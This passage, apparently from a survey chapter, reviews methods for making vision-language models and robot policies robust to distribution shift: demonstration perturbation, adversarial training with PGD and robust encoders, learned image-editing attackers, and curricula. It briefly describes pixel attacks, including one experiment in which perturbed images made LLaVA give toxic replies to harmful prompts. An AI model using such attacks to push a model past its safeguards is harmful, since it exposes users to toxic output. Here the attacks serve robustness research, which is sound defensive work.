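Training on 13,000 chart examples raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on eight benchmarks from 44.3% to 51.6%, including gains on general visual questions. Adding 39,000 mainly mathematical examples raised it to 52.5%. Ordinary GRPO on the combined data reached 50.7%, so the paired views account for only about 1.8 of the 8.2 points gained.

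### PerturBot and the habits of successful demonstrations

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, change the demonstrations instead of the loss. They target three shortcuts:

- In salience capture, the arm reaches for a prominent object near its wrist camera instead of the named one.
- In noun lock-in, a robot that has only ever picked up the bowl picks it up when told to push it.
- In motor inertia, the gripper closes on nothing and the arm lifts anyway.

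Successful demonstrations do not discourage these habits, because the shortcut and the real evidence always agree in them. The paper expresses this as $I(d;e\mid s) \approx 0$, meaning that, given the shortcut $s$, the evidence $e$ adds almost no information about the correct decision $d$. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind does not change this.

PerturBot makes three changes to the training data. An image editor adds objects to the wrist camera's images, away from the gripper's path, while the recorded action stays the same. A VLM writes detailed captions that specify, for example, which mug to grasp and where to hold it. The researchers also add segments from 400 recordings of random movements and failed attempts, labelling each segment with what the arm actually did.

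In 50 real-robot cases, π0.5 had to put a named object in a named container. It succeeded in 42% after ordinary fine-tuning, 48% with twice as many ordinary demonstrations, and 84% with PerturBot. In separate tests, salience capture fell from 68% to 20%, and lifting after an empty grasp fell from 82% to 24%. Each change alone raised success to between 52% and 56%, but these smaller gains are uncertain with only 50 cases. The layouts were new, but the objects came from the same 100-item pool as the training scenes, so the results are mainly evidence about new arrangements.

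Invariance is not enough if it comes from losing information the robot needs. Removing the wrist camera reduced salience capture to 12%, lower than PerturBot did, but overall success fell to 26%.

Liu, Sima and colleagues therefore propose a score, GroundFscore, that a model cannot raise by ignoring its input. Let $R$ be how much the action changes after an irrelevant edit, and $S$ the share of the required change that the model makes after a relevant one, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is

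$$\text{GF} = \frac{2S(1-R)}{S + (1-R)}.$$

A model that ignores its input has $R = 0$ but also $S = 0$, so it scores zero. Across 36 trained models, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding shortcut failures on the robot, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success.

### Who decides what is irrelevant

The lamp is irrelevant only while the task is to pick up the cup. If the owner says "switch on the lamp", the lamp becomes relevant and the cup irrelevant. Developers therefore have to decide what matters for each task, and in all three methods they do so through their rules for building or editing the examples.

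PAIR-VLA's rule treats everything except the robot, the target and the plate as background. This is wrong when a bottle stands between the gripper and the cup, because the arm has to go around it. The task-preserving view removes the bottle, but the model is still trained to give the same action. The rule for task-altering views can also be wrong, since rotating an orange may not require a different grasp.

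A model should sometimes respond even to a change in camera position. Huang and colleagues point out that moving the camera leaves the correct action unchanged only if the model expresses movements relative to the robot's base. If it expresses them relative to the camera, the correct output changes.

They also calculate the cost of a wrong label. Suppose two images have different correct outputs, $u_0$ and $u_1$, but training penalises any difference between the model's outputs, $D_0$ and $D_1$. The loss is

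$$\tfrac{1}{2}(D_0-u_0)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(D_1-u_1)^2 + \lambda(D_0-D_1)^2, \qquad\text{so at its minimum}\qquad D_0 - D_1 = \frac{u_0-u_1}{1+4\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 2$, the model makes only a ninth of the required change. If a cup moves 9 cm and this change is labelled irrelevant, the reach moves 1 cm and misses by 4 cm in both scenes. Huang and colleagues trained a small network with a deliberately misplaced penalty, and it kept 0.116 of the difference, close to the predicted 0.111. PPO optimises a different loss, so the exact fraction does not apply to PAIR-VLA.

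Wrong labels also reduced the benefit of the other two methods. When Liu, Sima and colleagues placed the added objects anywhere, including in the gripper's path, the recorded action was no longer right for some of the edited pictures. Success was 40%, compared with 52% when they kept the path clear, although with 50 cases the difference could be partly chance.

In BiPS, replacing the edited charts with randomly masked ones reduced accuracy on one chart benchmark from 49.4% to 44.8%, barely above the 44.3% for GRPO alone. A random mask may cover only irrelevant parts of the chart, so the original answer is still correct, but the training objective pushes the model away from that answer.

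## Adversarial training

Domain randomisation gives rare settings little weight, whereas adversarial training concentrates on the permitted changes that the current model handles worst. The designer's choice of which changes to permit largely determines what the model learns.

### Average success and worst-case success

Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the set of permitted changes $\delta$ to an input $x$ with correct output $y$. Adversarial training solves a min-max problem:

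$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{U}}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Adversarial training has an inner step that searches for the change that raises the loss most, and an outer step that adjusts the model to lower the loss under that change. Domain randomisation instead minimises the average loss over random changes.

Suppose a kitchen robot works by daylight 45% of the time, under a ceiling lamp 45% of the time and in dim light the remaining 10%. Two policies have these success rates:

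| | Daylight | Ceiling lamp | Dim light | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.2 |
| Policy B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.7 |

Training for average success favours A, while training for the worst case favours B. B scores ten points lower than A in the common conditions but fifty points higher in the rare one.

The choice matters out of distribution because the mix of conditions may change after training. If dim light makes up a share $w$ of the robot's work and the other two conditions split the rest equally, A succeeds at a rate of $0.9 - 0.7w$ and B at $0.8 - 0.1w$. B is better once $w$ exceeds one sixth. In a home that is dim half the time, B succeeds in 75% of attempts and A in 55%. B succeeds at least 70% of the time under any mixture of these three conditions, but that minimum doesn't apply to a fourth condition, such as a flickering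 lamp.

A strict worst-case objective also works badly if the permitted set includes conditions in which no policy can succeed. In total darkness, for example, every policy fails, so all policies have the same worst case and the objective no longer distinguishes A from B.

### Finding the worst change to an image

For images, researchers usually permit any change that moves each colour value by at most a bound $\epsilon$. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 allows a shift of eight levels, which people hardly notice. The standard search method is projected gradient ascent, known as PGD. Much like PIRL's prompt adversary, it repeatedly moves every colour value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls back any value that has moved further than $\epsilon$ from the original. The model then trains on the resulting image with the original answer.

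Small changes can have a large effect because they add up. Take a linear score $s(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$, where $x_i$ are the colour values. A change $\delta$ alters the score by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. To lower the score as far as possible, an attacker moves each value by the full bound, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative:

$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i w_i\delta_i \;=\; -\,\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

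The worst change therefore lowers the score by the bound times the sum of the absolute weights. A colour image of 336 × 336 pixels has 338,688 values. If every weight has magnitude 0.001 and $\epsilon$ is 8/255, the worst change lowers the score by about 10.6. Randomly moving each value up or down by 8/255 typically changes the score by only about 0.02. Random noise almost never points in the harmful direction, so randomisation is a poor defence against an attacker who searches for that direction.

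The same formula shows what adversarial training does to a linear model. Suppose one pixel is brighter than neutral by $m$ in pictures of cups and darker by $m$ in pictures of bowls. A weight $w$ on that pixel adds $|w|m$ to the model's margin, but the attacker can subtract $|w|\epsilon$. The pixel is useful only if $m$ exceeds $\epsilon$, so the model learns to ignore faint cues, even reliable ones.

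Because neural networks aren't linear, PGD may miss the most damaging change to the input. A model's accuracy under a particular attack is therefore an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy, and a stronger attack can lower the measured accuracy.

### Robust image encoders

Early defences for VLMs retrained only the image encoder, usually that of CLIP, which many VLMs use. Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *AdPO*, describe two of them. TeCoA, from 2022, trains the encoder so that an attacked image still matches the right text. FARE, from 2024, needs no labels. It keeps the embedding of an attacked image close to the embedding that the original encoder $\phi_{\text{org}}$ gave the clean one:

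$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

A FARE encoder produces embeddings much like CLIP's, so developers can put it into an existing VLM without retraining the language model. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that this similarity limits how robust the encoder can become. They built versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with different encoders and gave each LLaVA's usual training, so the encoders no longer had to imitate CLIP.

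The table shows the main results, averaged over two captioning or four question-answering datasets, with 500 images from each. CIDEr measures how closely a model's captions match those that people wrote, and good models can score above 100. The attacks had full access to each model and a perturbation bound of 8/255. They used several reference answers and were then repeated on the images where they had failed.

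| Encoder and training | Captions, clean (CIDEr) | Captions, attacked (CIDEr) | Questions, clean (%) | Questions, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial tuning of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
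| CLIP, adversarial tuning of LLaVA | 54.8 | below 1 | 36.6 | below 1 |

The encoders differ mainly in their adversarial training. ViT-B/16 was adversarially trained only on ImageNet, as a classifier. AdvXLCLIP-L was adversarially trained throughout its pre-training on web-scale image-text data. AdvXL-G had similar pre-training, followed by adversarial training on ImageNet. The last two rows come from a separate experiment that also trained LLaVA on attacked images.

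Malik and colleagues conclude that robustness learned from images alone transfers poorly to VLMs. ViT-B/16 has low scores under attack, but it also has by far the lowest clean scores of the ordinarily trained versions. It keeps 13% of its captioning score under attack, close to FARE's 15%. Its main weakness seems to be that its features are less useful for describing pictures, even without an attack.

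The encoder is also smaller than CLIP's and was trained on far less data than AdvXLCLIP-L. To check other encoders with little compute, the researchers fitted a linear map from each one's features to CLIP's and tested how well the combination classified attacked images. Several networks whose adversarial training used only ImageNet did badly, including the larger ConvNeXt-L. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the comparison can't separate the benefit of text from that of a much larger dataset.

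AdvXLCLIP-L is fairer to compare with CLIP because the two have the same architecture. On clean images, its CIDEr score is about four points lower than CLIP's and its accuracy is under three percentage points lower, which is a modest loss for anyone who expects attacks. Under the strongest attack, it still loses more than half of its captioning score.

### Training the language model on attacked images

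LLaVA's first training stage trains the projector, and its second trains the projector and language model to follow instructions. Malik and colleagues used the min-max objective in the second stage. At each step, they ran three rounds of PGD to search for the image change, within a bound of 4/255, that most reduced the probability of the correct text, and then trained the model on the changed image. They kept the encoder frozen.

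Starting from AdvXLCLIP-L, this raised accuracy on attacked questions from 25.9% to 30.2% but lowered accuracy on clean ones from 51.9% to 49.4%. Captioning scores also rose under attack and fell on clean images. Compared with ordinary CLIP, clean-image performance was about eight CIDEr points lower in captioning and five percentage points lower in question answering.

When started from CLIP, the same procedure nearly halved the clean captioning score and gave no protection. The researchers infer that adversarial training of a VLM requires a robust encoder, and a concurrent study they cite also found that it fails when it starts from ordinary CLIP. A likely reason is that an attack on a fragile encoder can make a picture of a sandwich produce the features of something else. The language model then has to describe a sandwich from features that don't represent one, and may learn to rely less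 on the picture.

All the CLIP results come from runs with a frozen encoder, so they don't show what would happen if CLIP's encoder could adapt. Letting the robust encoder AdvXLCLIP-L change lowered captioning performance under attack from 43.5 to 35.1 CIDEr, though clean performance rose slightly. Instruction tuning may erode the encoder's robustness without being able to restore it, because it uses far less data than pre-training did.

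*AdPO* takes the opposite approach, using the output of a whole VLM to train only the encoder. The model describes a clean image $x$ and an attacked copy $x_{\text{adv}}$. Its two descriptions become the preferred response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$. In one example, the clean picture yields a tray with a sandwich and fries, while an attack on the original encoder yields a man on a skateboard. The first loss adapts DPO:

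$$L_P = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x_{\text{adv}},q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x_{\text{adv}},q)}\right),$$

where $q$ is the question. This loss can fall because the skateboard sentence becomes less likely on the attacked image, without the right description becoming more likely there. Liu, Gui and colleagues acknowledge that $L_P$ does not greatly improve robustness on its own. They therefore add a second loss, $L_A$, that trains the model to give $y^+$ for the attacked image, and minimise $L_P+\lambda L_A$. A larger $\lambda$ favours performance under attack and a smaller one favours clean images. The second loss is close to ordinary adversarial training, so the preference loss probably does more to preserve clean performance than to resist attacks.

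*AdPO* saves computation by training the encoder inside a small VLM, whose language model has 450 million parameters, and then moving it to larger VLMs. When Malik and colleagues tested it, *AdPO* beat FARE on clean and attacked images, but the strongest attacks still severely reduced the performance of both methods.

### From invisible changes to fog

A model that resists every change of up to eight colour levels per pixel may still fail in ordinary bad weather, because most natural changes exceed that bound. If a grey counter has a brightness of 150 and a dark wooden one 60, replacing one with the other changes those pixels by 90 levels, more than eleven times the bound. Adversarial training gives no guarantee about such an image, so any benefit must come from what the encoder happened to learn.

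Malik and colleagues tested this with fifteen common corruptions at five levels of severity. The table shows how much of its captioning score each model lost between the mildest and harshest levels on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

| Captioning score lost (%) | CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 94.9 |
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 60.8 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 26.6 | 61.4 | 47.5 |
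| Snow | 13.6 | 50.2 | 22.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 31.2 |
| Elastic distortion | 33.6 | 32.6 | 23.7 |
| JPEG compression | 10.7 | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| Average of all fifteen | 24.3 | 51.6 | 35.7 |

Malik and colleagues emphasise that AdvXLCLIP-L beats the earlier robust encoders, but the comparison with plain CLIP is much less favourable. FARE, which is CLIP after adversarial fine-tuning, lost more performance than CLIP under thirteen of the fifteen corruptions. AdvXLCLIP-L lost less than CLIP under JPEG compression, Gaussian noise and elastic distortion, but about four times as much in fog.

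The linear example suggests why. Fog and low contrast shrink the differences between neighbouring parts of a picture, so a model that has learned to ignore faint differences may have little left to use. Compression instead adds small, scattered changes, more like those in an attack. This explanation fits the pattern, but the study didn't test it.

The damage depends on the task. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, the average loss was 12.7% for CLIP and 13.9% for the robust encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, which did better under seven of the fifteen corruptions. Many questions need less detail than a caption does. These figures compare the harshest level of each corruption with the mildest, not with a clean image, so a model that has failed at the mildest level can appear stable.

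In another experiment, adding random noise to each image at test time raised the ordinary CLIP-based LLaVA's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean images. The cosine similarity between its features for attacked and clean images rose from 0.53 to 0.71. The defence worked even when the attacker averaged over random noise while searching, but it failed against an attacker with complete knowledge of the defence. If a little noise can spoil the attack, the attacked images are unusual, and ordinary variation in lighting or camera noise will seldom produce them.

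Training for robustness to small image changes therefore helps models handle some natural disturbances but makes them worse at handling others. Such robustness is particularly weak evidence of how models will handle new scenes, because the corruption tests degrade familiar kinds of photograph without adding new objects, layouts or artistic styles. The adversarially tuned LLaVA also scored lower than the version with ordinary CLIP (84.8 against 86.4) on POPE, a hallucination test that asks whether objects are present in a picture. Malik and colleagues' claim that robust training improves the link between answers and images holds only in comparison with the other robust models.

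To make a model robust to changes of wording, adversarial training has to perturb the text. The embedding adversary in PIRL did this, but it added little measurable benefit when training already used several templates.

### An attacker that edits the scene

An adversary can add a misleading object to an image instead of making invisible changes. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains an image editor as the attacker and a VLM as the defender. If the question is whether a phone is to the left of a bottle, the attacker might put a canister near the phone. The correct answer stays the same, but the defender may now locate the wrong object.

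An untrained image editor was a poor attacker. Given a question about a bicycle's position relative to a boat, it simply added a bicycle. The researchers therefore began by building examples of good attacks. They extended images from the VStar spatial-relations dataset to make the scenes more crowded, inserted distracting objects away from those in the question, and kept the edits that made the defender fail. After fine-tuning the editor on these examples, they ran three rounds of the following procedure:

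1. The attacker edits clean images, and RL rewards it for fooling the current defender. It earns 1.0 for a valid edit that causes a wrong answer, 0.2 for a valid edit that does not, and 0 for an invalid edit.
2. The defender attempts each edited image ten times. The researchers keep the images that it gets right between three and seven times.
3. The defender trains on those images with a variant of GRPO, earning most of its reward for the right answer and a small bonus for the right format.

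An edit counts as valid if the areas around the objects in the question still look similar enough to the original. This stops the attacker from erasing the phone, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same. For example, adding a second bottle on the other side of the table would leave both areas intact but make the question ambiguous. The reward also requires the defender to fail twice in a row, but with deterministic decoding the second answer should normally repeat the first, so this adds little protection against lucky attacks.

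The defender was Qwen2.5-VL-7B. VStar tests attention to small details and positions, while HRBench uses very high-resolution images at two sizes. The table includes two controls, one trained on clean images and one on a fixed set of images with added distractions.

| Score (%) | VStar | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 71.0 | 64.1 | 64.9 | 77.1 |
| Clean images | 74.8 | 71.8 | 70.6 | 79.8 |
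| Fixed distractions | 76.1 | 67.1 | 66.8 | 78.2 |
| Attacker, round 1 | 75.6 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 80.1 |
| Attacker, round 2 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 69.9 | 80.4 |
| Attacker, round 3 | 80.3 | 72.4 | 71.5 | 80.0 |

The paper reports gains over the original model of 9.2 points on VStar and 8.3 on HRBench-4K. Training on clean images alone gave 7.6 of the 8.3 points on HRBench-4K, so the attacker added less than a point. It added more on VStar, where clean images alone gave only 3.8 of the 9.2 points. But the training images came from a VStar dataset, so VStar is closer to the training data than HRBench-4K is. The percentages imply that the VStar test had 238 questions, so the attacker's advantage over clean data was about 13 questions.

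Results with other models are stronger evidence for the attacker's value. Bao and colleagues used the images created against Qwen2.5-VL to train two Qwen3-VL and two Gemma-3 models. After the third round, training on these images gave higher scores than training on clean ones in all eight comparisons on VStar and HRBench-4K, by 1.6 to 4.6 points. Gemma-3-27B, for example, scored 63.3% on HRBench-4K after training on the edited images and 60.1% after training on clean ones. The attacker never trained against these four models, so its edits must expose some weaknesses that they share with Qwen2.5-VL.

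All of these tests use ordinary benchmark images, so the gains are evidence that the training transfers beyond the attacker's own edits. They are therefore more relevant to OOD generalisation than a high score against the attacker would be. However, the gains are in noticing details in photographs, and the study does not test whether the same training helps with drawings, unfamiliar wording or other large shifts.

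In the second round, training on only the hardest edited images gave a lower VStar score (73.1%) than training on the intermediate ones (77.3%) or on all of them (76.5%). Some of the hardest images may have had no clear answer, or have been too hard for the model to learn from. The method that worked best is therefore only partly a worst-case method, because the attacker looks for failures but the filter removes the most extreme ones before the defender trains.

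### Disturbing a robot's actions

*STRONG-VLA* (2026) notes that a robot's early mistakes can accumulate into failure, particularly in long tasks. Bounding the change to each image therefore doesn't bound how far the arm ends up from its intended path.

Robotics researchers have long used adversaries in training. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains an agent under worst-case disturbances in how the environment responds to it. Such methods need a simulator in which the agent can experience the consequences of its actions. Developers who fine-tune a VLA on recorded demonstrations often have no such interaction.

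In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapt the idea to recorded data. They first tested existing VLAs on LIBERO under 17 disturbances to the robot's actions, camera images, surroundings and instructions. Disturbances to the actions reduced success the most. Noise of 2.5% of the maximum allowable value reduced π0's success to 52.4%, and noise of 5% made it fail completely.

RobustVLA therefore adds worst-case noise to the demonstrated actions. In π0's flow matching, the model repeatedly predicts which way to move random noise towards a suitable action. Let $e$ be the error in that prediction. Adding noise $\delta$ to the demonstrated action changes the squared error to $\|e+\delta\|^2$, ignoring for simplicity the effect on the prediction itself. If no component of the noise can exceed $\epsilon$, the worst case is

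$$\sum_i\big(|e_i|+\epsilon\big)^2=\sum_i e_i^2+2\epsilon\sum_i|e_i|+n\epsilon^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of components. The noise adds a penalty on the sum of absolute errors, much as it added one on the sum of absolute weights in the linear example. In the actual method, the noise also changes the model's input, so PGD has to search for the worst case. The original loss stays in the objective to preserve performance without noise.

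RobustVLA penalises the model when a disturbance to the images or instructions changes its action but not the task. Because training time is limited, the method treats choosing which kinds of disturbance to train on as a bandit problem, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. An upper-confidence-bound rule favours the disturbances that have done the most harm so far, with a bonus for those rarely tried. The adversary therefore chooses the kind of disturbance as well as the worst action noise.

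RobustVLA raised success by an average of 12.6 percentage points across the 17 disturbances when built on π0, and by 10.4 when built on OpenVLA. On a real robot with four kinds of disturbance, it beat π0 by 65.6 points after 25 demonstrations and by 30 after 100. These are large gains for the conditions the method targets, but the main comparisons are with the unmodified models, so they don't separate the benefit of choosing harmful disturbances from that of training on any disturbances.

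The method also doesn't teach a robot much about recovering from mistakes. Changing a recorded action doesn't produce the camera image that would have followed the new action, so, unlike in RL, the robot never trains on the position its mistake would have led to.

Guo and colleagues also report that robustness to visual disturbances does not transfer to other kinds of disturbance. BYOVLA, which uses large external models to find and replace distracting parts of the camera image, improved π0 by an average of 4.0 points under visual disturbances but did not improve it under the others. This is a useful warning to buyers of "robust" robots, but it is weak evidence about adversarial training because BYOVLA only edits images and so had no obvious way to correct a noisy action or clarify an ambiguous instruction.

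### Overfitting to the attack

A model can learn to resist one attack without becoming generally robust, and testing with a single attack can easily overstate robustness. In evaluations of FARE at a bound of 8/255, the model's average captioning score was 39.0 CIDEr under a standard 100-step attack but only 13.0 under the combined attack, which searched more effectively within the same bound.

The adversarially tuned LLaVA was more consistently robust. It was trained with three PGD steps and a bound of 4/255, but Malik and colleagues found that it outperformed the version without adversarial tuning at bounds of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. It also performed similarly against attacks from a different family, which is good evidence that it learned more than the weaknesses of PGD. All these attacks make small changes to pixels, so they do not test generalisation to other kinds of change.

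Larger changes to an image can reverse one model's advantage over another. In another test, Malik and colleagues altered images to make LLaVA respond to about 1,200 harmful prompts with toxic text. When the changes were bounded at 16/255, the FARE version gave 274 toxic responses and the CLIP version gave 573. At 128/255, where the changes are plainly visible, FARE gave 626 and CLIP gave 541. The adversarially tuned version gave fewer toxic responses than CLIP at both bounds, with 196 at 16/255 and 261 at 128/255.

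A defender trained against a learned attacker may memorise the type of attack it sees most often. Bao and colleagues' attacker began with examples of added objects, but later also removed objects, replaced them and made nearly invisible changes. They argue that this variety prevents the defender from overfitting to one type of attack. The results on other benchmarks are consistent with that, but don't test it directly. A direct test would leave one kind of edit, such as removing objects, out of training and compare the defender's success on that kind with its success on the others. The false-caption experiments also lack such a test, because the models that learned to resist misleading captions had trained on the same kind of caption.

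## Curriculum learning

Bao and colleagues trained a VLM against an image editor. The VLM did best on edited images that it could already get right some of the time, and as it improved, the editor had to produce new kinds of edits to cause errors. A curriculum is a rule for changing the training material like this as the model learns.

Let $p_t$ be the distribution from which training draws its examples at step $t$. Ordinary shuffled training keeps $p_t$ fixed, while a curriculum changes it. Over $T$ steps, the model trains on the average distribution

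$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t.$$

Researchers use "curriculum" for three things. Presenting the same examples in a chosen order leaves $\bar{p}$ unchanged. Dropping examples, as GRPO's difficulty filter and DC-SFT do, changes $\bar{p}$. Generating new environments extends $\bar{p}$ to situations the original training set lacked.

A robot trained in progressively harder kitchens may cope with an unfamiliar one because of the order of training or because it has seen more kitchens. Telling these explanations apart requires a control run on the same kitchens in shuffled order.

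The standard reference for training from easy examples to hard ones is *Curriculum Learning*, a 2009 conference paper by Yoshua Bengio, Jérôme Louradour, Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston. The idea is older; *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Elman from 1993.

### Why order could matter

The order of training examples can matter even if the model eventually sees all of them, because many different settings of a neural network's weights fit the same training data, and early training influences which of them the network reaches.

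Starting a curriculum with easy examples is not always safe, because they can be the ones that a shortcut solves. Suppose a VLM is first trained on questions like "What colour is the banana?", where the answer is always yellow. It can learn to answer from the words alone. The SFT loss pushes up the score of a correct answer with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. Once the wording alone gives "yellow" a probability of 0.98, the push is only 0.02, so training does little to teach the model to use the picture. If the early examples had included green bananas, the model would have needed the picture to answer correctly. Green bananas may still correct the habit if they come later, because the loss on them will be large, but the model then has to unlearn the shortcut.

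Poyarkov and colleagues' robot experiments suggest that an early training stage can have lasting effects. The model that imitated demonstrations before PPO did worse in the execution tests than one that had the same amount of PPO but no imitation stage.

RL adds another reason to start with easier problems, because GRPO rarely gets any signal from problems that the model almost always fails. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 20%, the chance of a signal from eight attempts rises from 8% to 83%. In a single pass through the data, a hard problem that comes up too early usually gives no signal and isn't tried again.

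Curriculum learning can make training much faster without making the final model better. *GanitLLM* (2026) compares GRPO with shuffled and easy-to-hard ordering on Bengali mathematics problems, using text-only models. Final accuracy was nearly identical. The 4-billion-parameter model reached its best checkpoint after 600 steps with the curriculum and 2,300 without it, while the 0.6-billion-parameter model took 1,300 steps with it and 7,300 without.

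### Curr-ReFT: from yes-or-no questions to open answers

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models*, introduced a curriculum for small VLMs called Curr-ReFT. They had noticed that small models improved quickly on simple tasks, then became unstable on complex ones and got worse at tasks they had already mastered. Their curriculum changes the format of the answer, in three stages of GRPO:

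1. The model answers yes or no, and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.
2. It chooses from a list of options. When several options are correct, it earns 1 for choosing them all and 0.2 for choosing only some of them with no wrong ones.
3. It answers freely. In classification, the reward is the number of correct categories divided by the number of distinct categories in the answer and the key combined. If the picture shows a dog and a sofa and the model names a dog and a cat, it earns 1/3. In detection, where the model draws boxes around objects, it earns 1 if the average overlap with the correct boxes exceeds 0.5, plus a reward for the right format.

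Even a model that guesses at random will get some answers right in the early formats. On yes-or-no questions, more than 99% of its groups of eight answers will contain both right and wrong ones. But GRPO reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as a correct answer based on the image, so part of the training signal is noise.

After the curriculum, a self-improvement step trains the model by SFT on 1,520 responses that GPT-4o rated above 85 out of 100. These include text-only mathematics and general knowledge, and are meant to preserve the model's broader abilities.

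The main experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with 3,000 training examples each for detection, classification and mathematics. The out-of-domain tests for detection and classification used different image collections from those used in training. For mathematics, the model trained on geometry and other visual problems and was tested on counting objects in artificial scenes.

| Accuracy (%) | Detection, in-domain | Detection, out | Maths, in-domain | Maths, out | Classification, in-domain | Classification, out |
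|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 75.2 | 52.3 | 73.5 | 30.8 | 50.2 | 77.2 |
| RL without a curriculum | 88.3 | 64.2 | 78.8 | 74.1 | 62.9 | 94.7 |
| RL with the curriculum | 90.6 | 67.1 | 82.8 | 78.4 | 66.8 | 96.6 |
| Curriculum and self-improvement | 89.8 | 65.6 | 82.3 | 73.7 | 65.4 | 95.2 |

Most of the improvement over SFT comes from plain RL, which beat SFT by an average of 24 points out of domain. The curriculum added 3 more points there and 3.4 in-domain, so there is no sign that it helps specifically with unfamiliar conditions. The self-improvement step raised scores on general benchmarks but lowered all six scores in the table, leaving the out-of-domain mathematics score slightly below that of plain RL.

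The curriculum improved results on all six tests, but each gain was small. On the 500-question counting test, the model answered about 21 more questions correctly. Deng and colleagues also did not train a model on the three formats in mixed order. Training on several formats might help in any order, just as training on several prompt templates did.

The comparison with SFT has problems too. The learning rate for RL was 20 times that for SFT, so the SFT baseline may have been undertrained. The paper also gives two different scores for the original model on the counting test, 40.8% in one table and 17.8% in another. SFT made the model worse at counting if the first score is right, but considerably better if the second is.

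### VL-Cogito: changing the weights

A curriculum can also keep the same examples throughout and change how much each one counts. In *VL-Cogito*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way in three stages. They first dropped questions that the original model answered correctly more than half the time.

During training, the model attempts each question 16 times. The method multiplies the GRPO advantages by a weight that depends on the share of correct attempts, $a$. In the easy stage, the weight is

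$$F_{\text{easy}}(a) = \begin{cases}\sin(\pi a) & a < 0.5\\ 1 & a \geq 0.5.\end{cases}$$

The medium stage weights every question by $\sin(\pi a)$. The hard stage reverses the easy rule, so questions with $a \leq 0.5$ have full weight. A question that the model gets right in 2 of 16 attempts therefore has a weight of 0.38 in the first two stages and 1 in the last. The easy and medium stages ran for 100 steps each and the hard stage for about 200. The hard stage added a reward that encourages longer reasoning on difficult questions.

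The table shows average scores on ten benchmarks. The training data included the training sets of three of them, so the last column shows the average for the other seven.

| Training | All ten (%) | Other seven (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.1 | 49.0 |
| Hard weighting throughout | 58.7 | 49.5 |
| Three stages | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| GRPO with the length reward | 58.6 | 49.9 |
| Three stages with the length reward | 59.5 | 50.8 |

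The three stages improved on GRPO by 0.8 points, but using the hard weighting throughout improved on it by 0.6. The order of the stages may therefore account for only about 0.2 points. Yuan and colleagues argue that the curriculum also stabilises training when they add the length reward, which fits the higher score in the last row. Their main ablations do not test the stages in reverse or shuffled order.

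### Widening the range as the robot improves

In simulation, a curriculum can create new training conditions. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a humanoid robot hand entirely in simulation, and it then solved a real cube. Their method, automatic domain randomisation (ADR), generates steadily harder environments. According to *Physical AI* (2026), ADR widens the range of each setting once the policy performs well enough within the current range.

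Suppose the kitchen robot trains with table heights up to 1 cm above or below normal. The range widens by 0.5 cm each way if the robot succeeds in at least 80% of episodes at the edges, and narrows by the same amount if success falls below 50%. The robot succeeds in 43 of 50 episodes at the edges (86%), so the range becomes ±1.5 cm. A third of the training tables now have heights outside the old range. At the new edges the robot succeeds in 27 of 50 episodes (54%), so the range stays the same while training continues. When the robot reaches 41 of 50 (82%), the range widens to ±2 cm.

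Testing at the edges of the range is important because a robot can have a high average success rate without being ready for a wider range. A robot that always succeeds in the inner half of the range but only 60% of the time in the outer half averages 80%.

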